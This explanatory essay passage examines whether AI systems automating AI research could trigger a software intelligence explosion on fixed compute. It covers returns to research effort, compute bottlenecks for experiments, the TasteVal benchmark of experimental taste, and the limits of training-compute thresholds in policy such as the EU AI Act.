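Capability also depends on how a laboratory divides its compute between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better.

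These positions are closer than they appear. Sutton recommended algorithms that can put more compute to use, and did not claim that every program improves when run on more chips. Genewein and colleagues' own numbers also support a mixed view. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth in effective compute, extra spending for 38% and better hardware for 17%.

The factors in this division may not be independent. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, report that algorithmic progress has been about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the largest scale. Some new algorithms evidently help only in large models, so a laboratory that stopped buying chips would also lose part of the algorithmic gain.

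### Would scarce compute stall AI-driven research?

If software can improve without more hardware, AI systems that do AI research might set off an intelligence explosion on existing chips. Yudkowsky framed the general question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as one about returns on reinvestment. An AI can use its abilities to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, any of which may increase its abilities further. As in a nuclear chain reaction, whether the process keeps growing depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size.

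Yudkowsky took some of his evidence from human evolution. Our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but our achievements seem greater by far more than that, which suggests that returns to brain size did not diminish sharply over this range. But the brain's organisation also changed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more hardware from that of a better design.

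In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps to build more chips. The software loop is potentially the fastest, because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years. It is also the only loop that leaves the amount of hardware unchanged.

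The main obstacle to this loop is that ideas become harder to find. Economists describe the balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. It states how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the research workforce. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

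| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 |

Progress slows down if r is below 1 and speeds up if r is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held progress back.

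But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its workforce grows a thousandfold. If every idea needs an experiment, the laboratory still tests 100 ideas a week. It can choose better ideas to test, but there is a limit to how much better its choices can get. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

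Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so scarce compute need not stop an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model accounts for the growth in the size of frontier experiments as AI models get larger. If a laboratory gets four times as many chips but each useful experiment needs four times as much compute, it can run no more experiments than before. In this model, the two inputs are strong complements, so more labour alone may achieve little.

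The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may become less informative as frontier models grow, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them improve these extrapolations. Laboratories probably have the data to settle the question but have not published it.

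Other estimates put AI progress close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the current gain is about 9% per point and note that it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

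Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

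An intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down everything else, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to exceed 1 for an explosion. These estimates are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

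The model behind the 49% counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models, so the 49% does not resolve the objection about experiments. The model also uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research labour the chips can supply, which is narrower than Genewein and colleagues' meaning. Combining their tenfold annual growth with Tadepalli's threshold would therefore mix two different quantities.

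### Measuring results per unit of experimental compute

Researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them, which would ease the bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They call it experimental taste and define it as the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their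 attempts set the standard for that task.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computation and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

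The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. The models' final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because extra compute usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of compute adds one point to a score. A model that matches the expert with an eighth of the compute would then finish three points ahead with the same compute. A large saving in compute can therefore correspond to a small improvement in the score, so "twice the taste" does not mean results that are twice as good.

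The multiplier counts computation on the H100 but not the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval includes no improvement, but the multiplier also rose with reasoning effort across the lower settings. This is modest evidence that thinking can partly replace experiments on small tasks. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

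Several features of the tasks may make the models look more capable than they are. Each task has a clear score that a program can calculate quickly, but researchers at the frontier often have to decide how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. The strongest human participants checked how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure the variation.

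None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained anything new to the research literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The same was true of the experts' submissions. These results suggest that the benchmark measures skilled optimisation more than invention.

The benchmark also gives every participant its research question, so it does not test whether a model can find a good one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. Hall and Myers (2026) studied political economy research in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* and found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published,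 but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These gaps matter for forecasts because a multiplier of 2 on a single chip may not carry over to a laboratory with a hundred thousand chips. Jaffe and Sherburn measured serial compute, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the result in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. They put their growth rate into existing forecasting models, and in one the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their tasks.

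The growth rate also bears on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which left out research taste. With taste included, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range, but only if AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

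### Compute as a proxy in policy

Governments use compute as a stand-in for capability because they can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But the capability developers can get from that much compute changes every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years later a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 10²⁴. The figure would be 4.4 × 10²⁴ at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress and 10²³ at the highest, so a fixed threshold would miss the later model in every case.

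A limit on training compute also doesn't cover compute used after training. Developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it think for longer or by running many copies, and neither adds to the training total. Conversely, a developer who trains inefficiently can cross the threshold with an unremarkable model. Training compute is therefore most useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as someone keeps the threshold up to date. Finding out what a model can do requires testing it, with stated limits on thinking time and tools.

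The dispute about bottlenecks matters more for policies that restrict access to chips. If research labour and compute are strong complements, limiting the chips available for experiments would slow software progress almost in proportion. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with capable AI researchers could make up much of the loss. A restriction could then slow the training of large models but have much less effect on the search for better algorithms. The evidence supports both possibilities, so a government can't assume that a cap on chips would also cap AI progress.

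Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They also want reports on how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about a software explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A regulator who could ask for only one figure besides the number of chips should probably ask for the rate of efficiency progress.
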